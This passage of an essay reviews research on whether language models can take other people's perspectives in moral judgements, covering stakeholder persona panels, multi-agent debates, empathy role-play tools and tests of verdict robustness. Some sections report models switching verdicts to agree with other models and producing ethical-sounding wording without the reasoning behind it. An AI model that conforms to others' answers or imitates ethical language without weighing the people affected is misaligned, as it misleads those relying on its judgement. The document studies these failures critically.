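*Press Replay on Ethics*, a Uehiro Oxford Institute blog post about the experiment, attributes the nurse's switch to the legal adviser's explanation of the possible consequences of withdrawing a ventilator. But the reasons quoted from the nurse's vote, protecting patients who are benefiting from treatment and preserving the bond with them, sound closer to the deontologist's argument than to the legal adviser's. Both personas joined the panel at the same time, so the votes cannot show which of them caused the switch.

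It is also possible that neither did. Zohny ran each panel only once, at a temperature of 0.7, which leaves room for the same persona to argue and vote differently in another run. Suppose each continuing persona would choose one rule in 60% of runs and another in 40%, whoever else was on the panel. The chance that its vote would differ between two runs is:

2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48

If the four votes varied independently, at least three would differ in about 28% of such pairs of debates. If each persona instead chose the same rule 95% of the time, that would happen in about 0.3% of pairs. These percentages are invented, and we can't tell from two debates which is closer to the truth.

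The lottery's second win is equally hard to interpret. It could mean that the lottery is acceptable from many points of view, but Zohny notes that o3 may just favour options that seem fair and uncontroversial.

A better experiment would run each panel perhaps fifty times, replace one member at a time, and have the personas vote before the debate as well as after it. ADEPT's personas voted only at the end, so the tables show their final votes but not whether anything they heard changed their minds.

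### What discussion does without new perspectives

Some of the change in judgement during a debate may come from discussion itself. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models judge moral dilemmas alone and then in groups of two or three identical copies. The copies had no stakeholder roles or private information. They discussed each dilemma for six rounds, tried to agree, and then privately rated, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it would be to break a moral rule for the greater good.

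Groups of models gave higher ratings than single models in personal dilemmas, where someone directly harms one person to help others, for example by pushing him to his death to save five. Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, where the harm is less direct, as when someone flips a switch.

The researchers measured this with a model of the odds that a rating Y will be above any given point k on the scale:

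log[P(Y > k) / P(Y ≤ k)] = βG − κₖ − b

G is 1 for a group and 0 for a single model, κₖ is the threshold for that point on the scale, and b allows for differences between dilemmas and repetitions. The estimate of β for personal dilemmas was 0.594, so being in a group multiplied the odds of a higher rating by e^0.594, or about 1.8. If a single model had a 50% chance of rating an act above 4, a group member would have about a 64% chance.

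All six models became more willing to accept harm for the greater good when in groups. The effect was largest in Gemma 3 (β = 1.65) and smallest in GPT-4.1 (0.57), where it was significant only in groups of three. Groups of people show the same shift, apparently because they pay more attention to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues think the causes in models are different and vary from model to model, but their evidence for this is less clear. They report that groups of models became more impartial between strangers and people close to them, while their model-by-model results show no significant increase in impartiality and three significant decreases.

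Both ADEPT panels had a discussion, so this effect can't explain why the nurse and the consequentialist moved their votes away from a rule that takes a ventilator from one patient to save another. But the effect does mean that a difference between a panel's recommendation and a single model's answer is weak evidence that the stakeholders' perspectives mattered. A better comparison would be to have six copies of o3 with no personas debate the same rules.

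The order of speakers can matter too. In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) took 1,000 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing posts on which commenters had disagreed most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged who was at fault, and pairs that disagreed read each other's explanations and judged again, for up to four rounds.

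When both models in a pair answered at the same time, they changed their first verdicts in these percentages of the 1,000 cases:

| Pair | Changes by one model | Changes by the other |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Claude | GPT-4.1, 3.1% | Claude, 28.2% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | GPT-4.1, 0.6% | Gemini, 41.2% |
| Claude and Gemini | Claude, 34.1% | Gemini, 33.3% |

These figures include cases in which the models agreed immediately. GPT-4.1 and Gemini disagreed at first in 46.4% of cases, so Gemini changed its verdict in almost nine out of ten of those.

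GPT-4.1 rarely changed its verdict in this table, but it was much more likely to follow another model when they took turns. When Claude answered first, GPT-4.1 agreed immediately in nearly 90% of cases, compared with 66% when neither had seen the other's answer. When GPT-4.1 answered first, Claude agreed immediately in only about 40%. Across all the experiments, seeing a verdict earlier in the same round multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of choosing it by 8.7, Gemini's by 5.2 and Claude's by only 1.05.

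The instructions also affected how often a model changed its verdict. The original prompt told the models to find the correct verdict and not to change their answers just to agree. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen gave more weight to reaching agreement, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict five times as often with Claude and eighteen times as often with Gemini.

Each experiment was run once, but with 1,000 cases the overall rates are probably reliable for the models tested. Those models are now several generations old, and current ones may be more or less easily swayed. ADEPT's prompts include the earlier dialogue, so replacing two speakers changes what the others read before they speak again. It would also help to shuffle the speaking order, because otherwise a stakeholder might seem persuasive just for having gone first.

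### Letting the model choose the stakeholders

The user chooses who is on ADEPT's panel, so ADEPT can't test whether a model would notice a missing stakeholder. In *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*, Zhong, Shetty and colleagues (2025) had the model choose the personas. Their framework, EthosAgents, generates six for each health dilemma, each with a name, a core value, an ethical framework, a right or duty, an emotion and a stakeholder role. One example is the Public Health Steward, a utilitarian who represents public health systems and has a duty to reduce harm to the population.

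Each persona comments on the dilemma, and the main model summarises the comments in a single answer. The researchers tested this on 1,649 situations from VITAL, a collection of health questions on which people's values differ. A separate program measured what percentage of the relevant values each answer covered:

| Main model | Answering directly | With six invented personas |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.4 | 44.3 |
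| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.3 | 42.7 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 18.9 | 25.4 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 20.8 | 23.1 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 19.4 | 22.3 |
| Gemma-7B | 38.6 | 30.2 |
| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 21.1 |

The personas helped five models and made two worse. Even the best answers left out more than half of the values. Some of the improvement may have come from DeepSeek-R1, which invented the personas and is much larger than most of the models in the table. A fair comparison would give the main model six comments from the same helpers, without assigning the helpers roles.

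These scores measure what an answer mentions, so they can rise without any change in what it recommends. An answer about the ticket office could mention independence, safety, cost and the clerk's job and still recommend the app for the same reason as it would without the personas. To test whether the personas had any influence, the researchers would need to compare recommendations with and without them, then remove one persona at a time.

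In another mode, the framework picks the persona that best fits a value the user has specified and bases its answer on that persona's comment. This is useful for getting an answer from a chosen standpoint, but a council that used it to favour saving money would hear mainly from someone like the treasurer, and the other five personas would have little chance to change its mind.

### Playing the worker

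Some tools leave the judgement and most of the imagining to a person. In *A Day in Their Shoes* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 100 people in China played through a day as a janitor, firefighter, police officer or caregiver, with 25 assigned to each job. The researchers chose these jobs because people look down on them or associate them with dirt, danger or servitude.

GPT-4o described a situation at work and suggested some responses. The player chose one or typed something else, and the model continued the story. It also included scenes from the worker's home life, such as a missed family birthday, and ended with a summary and questions to think about. People who did these jobs tried the stories beforehand, and the researchers revised the prompts in response.

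Afterwards, players gave higher ratings on most questions about the job, including its pressures and its value to society. Ratings did not rise significantly for the value of police officers and firefighters, or for the stress and risk of firefighting. Players also reported strong empathy for the workers and a sense of closeness to them.

The before-and-after ratings are reasonable evidence that players learned something, or at least thought they had. The evidence about empathy is much weaker, because Yuan and colleagues measured players' empathy for the workers only after the story. They measured general empathy beforehand, but that doesn't show how players already felt about janitors. The study had no control group, so reading a short article by a janitor might have worked just as well. It also didn't measure whether anyone treated workers differently afterwards.

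Interviews with 15 players reveal more about what they imagined. One player compared a caregiver's employer, who suddenly changed plans, to her own boss. Another, playing a police officer, left work to celebrate his child's birthday. The story allowed this, but he then remarked that a real officer might have to stay on duty.

Both players' perspective-taking was self-oriented, which the design encourages by including details that help players picture themselves in the role. Self-oriented perspective-taking may work well for a feeling that most people share, such as annoyance at an interrupted meal. It is less likely to reveal what someone who has cleaned streets for twenty years no longer minds or has come to take pride in.

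One player also worried that the dangers in the firefighting story would strengthen a stereotype. She said the story might increase sympathy for firefighters but make people less willing to join the profession or encourage a relative to join.

### Restating a real person's complaint

In *PerspectiveCoach*, Olson, Guzmán and Kunneman (2026) recruited 18 software developers and showed them a post by an affected social media user about the public harassment and sexualisation of Muslim women during Eid in 2021. The developers had to restate the user's experience in their own words over five rounds. A chatbot based on GPT-4 pointed out what they had missed, discouraged copying, and flagged moral judgements that were not in the post.

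This setup gives the model less opportunity to invent a viewpoint, because the source is a real post and the developer writes the account of it. The chatbot can still misread the post, and the post's author was not there to correct it.

The developers liked the tool. On a five-point scale, they gave it an average of 4.74 for helping them consider other perspectives and 4.68 for helping them reflect on their own design decisions. But the researchers recruited them through a website where payment depends on approval of their work, which may have encouraged favourable answers. (Some of the reported fractions also fit 19 participants better than 18.)

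Olson and colleagues used several measures of how similar the restatements were to the original post, including one that compared meaning using embeddings. The average score for meaning rose by 6.4% from each developer's first attempt to their best one, but fell by 10.8% from the first attempt to the last.

The rise is weaker evidence of learning than it appears, because the researchers picked each person's best attempt after seeing the scores. The best of five attempts can't score lower than the first, so random variation alone would produce an average improvement. The fall may also be misleading, because once the chatbot judged that a developer had understood the post, it often moved on to the developer's own position and possible design changes. The last text was then no longer a plain restatement.

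For comparison, four pairs of people from a software research group described bad experiences with software and restated each other's accounts. Their first attempts scored 0.59 for similarity in meaning to the originals, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.55 for the developers' first attempts. The pairs wrote about different events, for someone they could talk to, so this small difference doesn't show that a human partner works better than a chatbot.

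Four of the eight people asked for changes, including one to a restatement that had scored above the median on all four similarity measures. The person whose experience is being restated can notice a wrong emphasis that similarity scores don't detect. Olson and colleagues suggest inviting people who have written such posts to create the practice material and letting them edit or withdraw it.

### Trying to influence simulated institutions

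In HoPeS (Human-Oriented Perspective Shifting), the user plays one stakeholder and language models play the others. *Simulating multiple human perspectives in socio-ecological systems using large language models* (Zeng, Brown and colleagues, 2025) connects this role-play to a computer model of land use. An environmental group and a land users' association lobby a central institution, which sets targets for meat production and protected land and divides the budget between them. After each role, a separate chatbot asks the user to reflect.

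One person with expertise in land-use policy tried the system, first as an observer and then as the researcher who supplies the other parties with data. As an observer, he or she was frustrated by how cautious the institution was and how unclear the simulated researcher's advice was. After taking over that role, the user recommended moving money towards agriculture. The table shows agriculture's share of the budget:

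| Stage | Recommended | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No figure given | 45% |
| 2 | 60% | 55% |
| 3 | 70% | 60% |
| 4 | 70% | 45% |

At the last stage, the environmental group objected and asked for at least half the budget for conservation. The institution gave conservation 55%. The user reported feeling disappointed, found it hard to have influence while staying politically neutral, and wanted to try again and emphasize more the bad consequences of ignoring the advice.

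Zeng and colleagues point out that governments often treat scientific advice this way, and the user may well have learned something about how that feels. But the role was close to the user's own expertise. Before starting, the user admitted they had not considered the other stakeholders and planned to tailor the advice to the central institution. The user never played the environmental group whose objection counted against the recommendation, and drew a lesson from the defeat that was mostly about persuasion.

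The researchers present this as a demonstration, and it can't be much more with one user and one run of each role. An AI assistant wrongly wrote that meat supply had fluctuated significantly, and the user submitted the report without correcting it, which shows how easily a user can adopt a tool's errors. The researchers say that good methods for combining what people learn from several roles do not yet exist.

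### If the imagination is the user's

When the user does the imagining, it matters much less whether the model imagines anything. Readers can imagine a character's life through a novel, although the book imagines nothing. The user also has their own judgement, which other people can ask them to defend. This avoids much of the uncertainty about which judgement a model would return to after playing a role.

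Playing a stakeholder in a simulation doesn't make the information about that person any more accurate. A councillor who plays a blind commuter in an interactive story may vividly remember searching for buttons on a phone and have no reason to suspect that a real blind commuter's day is different. In an experiment with couples, imagining a partner's day left people slightly more confident but less accurate, so high ratings from players and developers are poor evidence that they understood the people portrayed.

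Users may also enjoy feeling considerate without changing anything. Olson and colleagues cite the media scholar Lisa Nakamura's warning that empathy technology can improve people's moral self-image without giving any power to the people they imagine. None of the studies of these three tools tested whether users later made better decisions for the people concerned.

A council could run such a test with volunteers, who would read the plan for the ticket office, vote and give their reasons. Some would then play the commuter, some would play a commuter whose complaint was wrong, some would read an equally long factual summary, and some would read Ruth's own letter. Everyone would then vote again. The test includes the mistaken complaint because a change of vote is only useful if it responds to something true. If the mistaken story changed as many votes as the accurate one, the council would know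 that the tool was persuasive and would need to check every story with passengers before using it.

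## Whether a simulation without feeling can count as perspective-taking

An employer rejects a job applicant because of a gap in her employment history. She explains that she left work to care for a dying parent. Kidder and colleagues gave GPT-4 a case like this and asked whether the employer should reconsider if the rest of the application was appealing. The answer included reasons on both sides, such as the skills that carers develop and the risk that other skills had gone out of date. When asked which way it would decide, the model leaned towards reconsidering.

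Most applicants would be glad of that answer. But Kidder and colleagues argue that even a model that always decided correctly might fail to give the applicant something she deserves, because it would not have tried to see her case from her side.

### The right to be an exception

Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People have a right to be an exception. When a rule based on other people's cases counts against someone, and she says that her case is different, whoever judges her should make an effort to see it as she does. They may still turn her down, but refusing to make the effort is disrespectful.
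2. Getting the decision right is not enough. A lender who decides at random may be right about an unusual applicant, but only by luck.
3. Language models judge people by their similarity to others, using patterns in text that is mostly not about the person in question.
4. Considering someone as a possible exception takes empathy, which means using one's own mind to simulate hers. Language models have no mental states to do this with.

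If all four claims are true, a model can be accurate about the applicant without honouring her "right to be an exception", a phrase from Sarah Cen and Manish Raghavan's writing on rules based on data. The idea also has a basis in law. The US Supreme Court held in *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976) that a court deciding on a death sentence must consider the individual offender's character and record.

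Kidder and colleagues compare empathy with two other ways of judging people. An employer could reject the applicant because people with gaps in their records tend to leave again, which is prediction by correlation. Or the employer could apply a general theory of how people behave, for example that people who give up a salary for a relative take their commitments seriously. The employer would then be considering her motives but still treating her as an example of a type. An employer who empathises with her looks for what makes her different. Kidder and colleagues don't claim that empathy is always the best method, since it can make people too forgiving and lead them to favour those who resemble them.

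The example of the lender shows only that the applicant's circumstances must affect the decision, which isn't enough for the argument, because a judge might meet that condition without feeling anything. GPT-4 may have met it, though one exchange can't establish this. Kidder and colleagues did not ask about the same applicant with a worse excuse, so the model might have recommended reconsidering almost anyone.

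### Whether models only compare cases

Kidder and colleagues say that a model can assess people only "on paper", from historical data, while a human judge can go beyond it. But the applicant's explanation is new information about her, not historical data, and it affects every word of the model's answer. The model interprets that information using what it learned from other people's lives, but much of what a hiring manager knows about caring for the dying also comes from other people's lives.

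The evidence has also changed since they wrote in 2024. They relied partly on Ullman's altered false-belief stories, but newer models get many of these right. Researchers have also since found that at least one model stores what each character in a story believes. These findings make "correlational prediction" a poor description of everything models do, though they don't prove that models imagine people.

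A human judge can also meet the applicant and notice things that nobody has written down. This advantage comes from meeting her, so a manager who only reads her form doesn't have it either.

Research on simulated survey respondents offers better support for their worry. Jia and colleagues found that their personas were least accurate for people who gave unusual answers, and someone who claims to be an exception is likely to be one of those people. A model might read the applicant's explanation and still treat her as a typical carer. That mistake would wrong her whether or not judging people well requires feeling, and more information about her might correct it.

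Whether models can imagine someone's view depends on what imagining means. If it means simulating that view with a mind that has feelings of its own, then a model without feelings can't do it, however well it performs. If it means working out how things look to a particular person, then we have to test models to find out whether they can, and the results so far are mixed.

### What shared feeling might add

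Many psychologists divide empathy into three components: cognitive empathy (understanding how another person perceives and experiences their situation), affective empathy (sharing the person's feelings), and empathic concern (the motivation to help). Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), who describe these components in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, use "perspective-taking" as another name for cognitive empathy. By this definition, a model can take someone's perspective to some degree even if it never shares their feelings.

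Coplan would not call that empathy, because her definition requires affective matching. The disagreement is therefore partly about words, but there is also a substantive question about what the applicant would lose if nobody who considered her case felt anything.

The psychologist Anat Perry argued in 2023 that someone who receives empathy from an AI rather than a human would lose a lot. As Tagesson and Stenseke report her view, people like empathetic messages from an AI until they learn where the messages came from, because they then realise that nobody is sharing their pain and that the message took no effort. Human empathy takes effort and people have a limited supply, so receiving it is a sign that one matters to somebody.

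Tagesson and Stenseke reply that the value of empathy cannot depend only on the recipient's attitude. A parent's empathy is good for a child whatever the child thinks of it, and therapy doesn't become worthless because some people distrust therapists. They also doubt that empathy has to be scarce. In one study, people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathetic and were more likely to hug a member of another social group. The people they hugged would probably not have thought the hug less genuine because of what the huggers had learned.

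The point about attitudes is good, but it weakens part of their own argument. They predict that people will come to see an AI's care as authentic once companies build systems that respond to one person above all others. But if a recipient's doubts don't make empathy worthless, believing in it doesn't make it genuine either. The study of hugs also involved people who presumably felt something, so it is weak evidence about a system that doesn't.

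In *In praise of empathic AI*, Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues ask whether an AI's expressions of empathy benefit people, leaving aside whether it can really empathise. They think these expressions can make people feel understood, and cite a study in which the raters, who were health professionals rather than the patients themselves, preferred ChatGPT's bedside manner to that of physicians answering questions online. In their own conversations with ChatGPT, they found that it didn't tire, expressed empathy equally for different groups, and declined to favour the person it was empathising with over others.

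The researchers also warn that a system that empathises with everyone unconditionally may encourage someone who wants to exploit a partner. People may also get worse at empathising if they leave it to machines, and may find other people's more limited sympathy disappointing. They say users should know when an expression of empathy comes from an AI.

Jason D'Cruz is an author of both this article and the one on the right to be an exception. The two are consistent, because feeling heard is different from having one's case considered. A program could reject the applicant for the gap, and a model could then send her a warm letter about her loss. She might feel understood even though her explanation had made no difference. Or someone could read her explanation carefully and give her an interview because of it, but she might not feel heard if the news came in a curt email.

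### Doing the same job without feeling

Functionalism is the view that what makes something a belief, a pain or an act of imagination is what causes it and what it causes. A functionalist could say that a system, whether a brain or a computer, takes the applicant's perspective if her circumstances lead it to represent how things looked to her, and if that representation affects its judgement in the right way.

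The random lender fails this standard, but a model could meet it. Some functionalists would go further and say that feelings are also defined by their function, so a sufficiently complete system would have them, but the argument about perspective-taking does not depend on that claim.

A critic can answer that nothing is at stake for the model. A manager who has lost a parent, or dreads losing one, knows why someone would give up a job at such a time, and might lie awake after treating the applicant unfairly. The model has no parent and loses nothing if it is wrong. Its answer may give her grief a great deal of weight, but on the critic's view there is nobody there to care about it. Tagesson and Stenseke accept that lacking lived experience may prevent an AI from sharing feelings, but they do not think this rules out understanding them.

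The functionalist can ask how "mattering" changes what someone does. When the applicant's grief matters to a manager, he reads her letter twice, asks a question that isn't on the form, and argues for her when it would be easier to follow the rule. A model could in principle do all these things. A manager who feels nothing by his fortieth interview can still make himself give her a fair hearing. The critic may fairly reply that he is drawing on what he has felt before, but then he can take her perspective without sharing her feelings at the time.

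The objection seems stronger as an argument about caring than about perspective-taking. A con artist may understand exactly what a grieving daughter fears and use it to rob her. He has taken her perspective in the sense that he represents the situation as she experiences it, but her suffering doesn't matter to him as it should. If he can do this without concern, then perspective-taking doesn't require concern. But he has feelings of his own, so his case doesn't show that a being without feelings could understand her as well.

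That leaves open whether the applicant deserves concern as well as understanding. Kidder and colleagues think the effort of empathising may show respect, and they propose asking people how much accuracy they would give up for it. Suppose a model decides 90 out of 100 appeals correctly, and a panel that tries to see each case from the applicant's side decides 80 correctly. Some applicants would choose the panel, and they would not obviously be wrong to do so, although it would decide ten more appeals incorrectly.

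### The facsimile problem

Even someone who accepts the functionalist view needs to know whether a model performs the function of perspective-taking or only imitates its results. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), published in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities call for tests that can tell the difference. One of them, the philosopher Joshua May, explained to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site, that moral performance means producing morally appropriate answers, while moral competence means doing so on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

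The facsimile problem is the difficulty of telling real moral reasoning from an imitation that produces the same text. According to a news report, *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics*, the researchers use the term for answers that may only mirror patterns in training data. The problem particularly affects role simulation. Many people have written about giving up work to nurse a parent, so a model could produce a moving and possibly accurate speech for the applicant by recombining what they wrote.

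*UAB Reporter* describes several proposals for dealing with this:

- Researchers should write cases that are unlikely to be in the training data. One of the roadmap's examples involves artificial insemination and a very strange set of family relationships. Few people can have discussed such a case, so a model has little to copy.
- They should ask the same question in different words and formats. Models have given opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to write a short reply or choose from a list.
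- They should vary the details of each case, including some that matter morally and some that don't. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party. It is no better on a Monday than on a Tuesday.
- They should develop separate tests for different cultures, because what counts as relevant varies. May and his co-authors don't think a clever test can remove this difficulty.

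May doesn't think current systems are morally competent, but he thinks future ones might be. His definition of competence does not mention feeling. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), which discusses the roadmap, sets a higher standard, arguing that good answers don't show that a system has the moral understanding or concern that would normally underlie a moral judgement. Varying the details of a case could provide evidence of understanding. It is less clear what kind of answer could provide evidence of concern, if concern includes a feeling.

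Most existing research was not designed to separate competence from imitation. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 68 scored models on their verdicts and 28 checked whether judgements were consistent across similar cases or repeated questions. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reanalyses *MOREBENCH* and attributes some of the models' low marks to the wording and coverage of the benchmark's checklists. It concludes that models can identify and weigh moral considerations in structured dilemmas, but that this ability does not settle whether they judge for the right sort of reasons.

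### What happens when researchers change the details

Some researchers have already tried changing details that should make no difference. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 personal conflicts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Another model rewrote each one in 11 ways, and GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged who was at fault. The researchers also changed the instructions for a smaller set. The verdict changed this often:

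| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (repeated runs) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A remark meant to sway the model | 10.8% |
| The point of view of the story | 24.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Same instructions, moved to a different part of the prompt | 22.5% |

Trivial edits made no more difference than running the same prompt again. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed almost a quarter of the verdicts, although the events stayed the same. This seems to count against a system that is supposed to consider how things look to different people, but the change of viewpoint may not explain the whole effect, because the rewriting also removed the forum's slang and the researchers adapted the instructions to each format.

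In one of the conflicts, a man questioned his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three blamed him. Across all the conflicts, statements like this made the models slightly more likely to blame the narrator. A person who insists that her case is different might therefore be judged more harshly for saying so. This isn't necessarily unreasonable, since insisting on one's innocence can be evidence of a bad attitude, but it puts innocent people at a disadvantage.

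*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports larger effects. Adding irrelevant but emotionally charged material to the prompt could shift models' moral judgements by over 30%, and negative material was especially likely to lead to immoral choices.

In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) found more stability in newer models. They wrote 1,000 short moral stories with AI help and added irrelevant details, unrelated conversations, or emotional texts from the distractor study. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then listed the morally relevant features. The models often listed a different number of features after the additions, but the meaning of the features mostly stayed the same. Lists for the clean and altered versions of a story had an average similarity of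 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists about unrelated stories.

This is encouraging, though unrelated stories are a weak baseline. It would help to know how similar a model's two lists are when it reads the same story twice without a distractor. Kilov and colleagues point out that a model could score perfectly by giving the same generic list every time. They also measured only what the models noticed, so a model could list the same features with and without a distractor and still reach a different verdict.

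A model must respond to relevant changes as well as ignore irrelevant ones. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios to change their meaning. One scenario described a person who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves, and the reworded version changed the purchase to food for their children. People's average moral rating fell from 2.56 to −0.32, while GPT-4o-mini's went from 3.70 to 3.81. GPT-4o-mini would therefore have done very well on a test that rewarded only stability. It is an old, small model, though, and current ones may well respond to the change.

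### Safe answers, compliant answers and ethical processing

In *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?*, Fukui (2026) proposes separating three things that researchers often measure together. Safety means not producing harmful output. Compliance means reproducing the vocabulary and behaviour that the instructions ask for. Ethical processing means deliberating, considering other perspectives, applying principles consistently and recognising other people as individuals. In the applicant's case, a safe reply wouldn't insult her, and a compliant one would mention "individual circumstances" because the employer's instructions did, but a reply could do both without any consideration of her circumstances.

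Fukui, a psychiatrist who treats sexual offenders, compares compliance without processing to a familiar clinical problem in which some patients learn to talk fluently about empathy for their victims but don't change their behaviour. Clinicians treat that fluency as a warning sign.

Fukui studied the difference in models by running more than 600 simulations in which ten copies of a model talked in a group while a scripted facilitator put them under growing social pressure. The copies could speak publicly, whisper to one another and write private monologues. Fukui measured deliberation depth by counting phrases such as "from her perspective" and "another option", and separately counted references to other members' names and circumstances. In English, GPT-4o mini averaged 4.0 for deliberation depth, compared with 43.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yet GPT-4o mini repeated the wording of the ethical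 instructions more closely than the other models in nearly every condition.

The distinction is more convincing than the measurements. A model can write "from her perspective" and then ignore her, so counting the phrase doesn't solve the facsimile problem. Longer answers also tend to contain more of whatever is being counted. After adjusting for length, Qwen3 scored higher than Claude in English on both deliberation and references to others. Fukui calls the measures coarse and the four types of processing he derives from them tentative.

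### A test using the job applicant

A better test of perspective-taking would change facts about a person and look at the model's decision rather than its wording. Suppose a job applicant has an 18-month gap in her work history, and her last employer reports that she left without working her notice. She explains that doctors told her her father had only weeks to live. He lived for another 16 months. The model has to say whether she should get an interview.

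In one altered version, the doctors had expected her father to live for years. He still dies after 16 months, so the only difference is what she had reason to believe when she left, and her excuse for leaving without notice is weaker. In another, her employer had refused her unpaid leave, which makes her excuse stronger. The changes go in opposite directions so that a model can't pass by judging her more harshly whenever the story changes.

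Two more versions make changes that shouldn't matter. In one, her father's illness affects his lungs instead of his heart. In the other, she tells the same story in plainer words. The researchers would run each version several hundred times in separate conversations. The table shows invented results for three models, as the percentage of runs that recommend an interview:

| Version | Model A | Model B | Model C |
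|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 95 | 70 |
| Doctors had expected him to live for years | 45 | 95 | 66 |
| Employer had refused unpaid leave | 85 | 96 | 74 |
| Lung disease instead of heart disease | 72 | 95 | 52 |
| Same facts in plainer words | 68 | 94 | 41 |

Let P₀ be the percentage for the original and Pₖ the percentage for version k. For the n relevant changes, let dₖ be 1 if the change should help her and −1 if it should hurt her. Then responsiveness R is:

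R = (1/n) Σ dₖ (Pₖ − P₀)

For the m irrelevant changes, instability I is:

I = (1/m) Σ |Pₖ − P₀|

Model A has an R of 20 and an I of 2, so its answers depend mostly on the applicant's reasons. Model B has 0.5 for both. Its answers are favorable to her and very stable, but it would apparently interview almost any carer, so her reasons make almost no difference. Model C has an R of 4 and an I of 23.5, so its answers depend more on how she writes than on what happened to her.

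Some instability is due to chance. With 400 runs of each version and a rate near 70%, two identical versions would typically differ by about three percentage points, so Model A's I of 2 could be due to chance. Recording percentages is also better than counting reversed decisions. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measures both the shift in a model's preference and how often it crosses 50%. Model A's decision would count as reversed because it would recommend an interview in most runs of the original, but in fewer than half if the doctors had expected her father to live for years. A fall from 95% to 55% would be larger than Model A's but would not count as a reversal.

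The test could also show whether role simulation contributes anything. The model would first write a statement as the applicant, then decide the case in a separate conversation, using the statement and her employment record. If the statement includes "I had no choice" regardless of what the doctors told her, the simulation has left out the fact that mattered. If the statements differ but the decisions don't, the model represented her view, but that view didn't affect the decision.

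Employers disagree about what excuses leaving without notice, so researchers would need to decide in advance which changes to the case count as relevant, preferably with help from people who have cared for a dying relative and people who hire. They would also need many unpublished cases, because a model could pass this case by having learned that people forgive those who rush to a deathbed. It would be harder to pass a hundred unfamiliar cases that way.

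A model might pass every part of this test and still feel nothing for the applicant, since the test doesn't measure feeling. But it would show whether her side of the story affected the decision, which GPT-4's sympathetic answer cannot show. Hiring managers should take the test too, because some of them may pay less attention to her reasons than Model A does.
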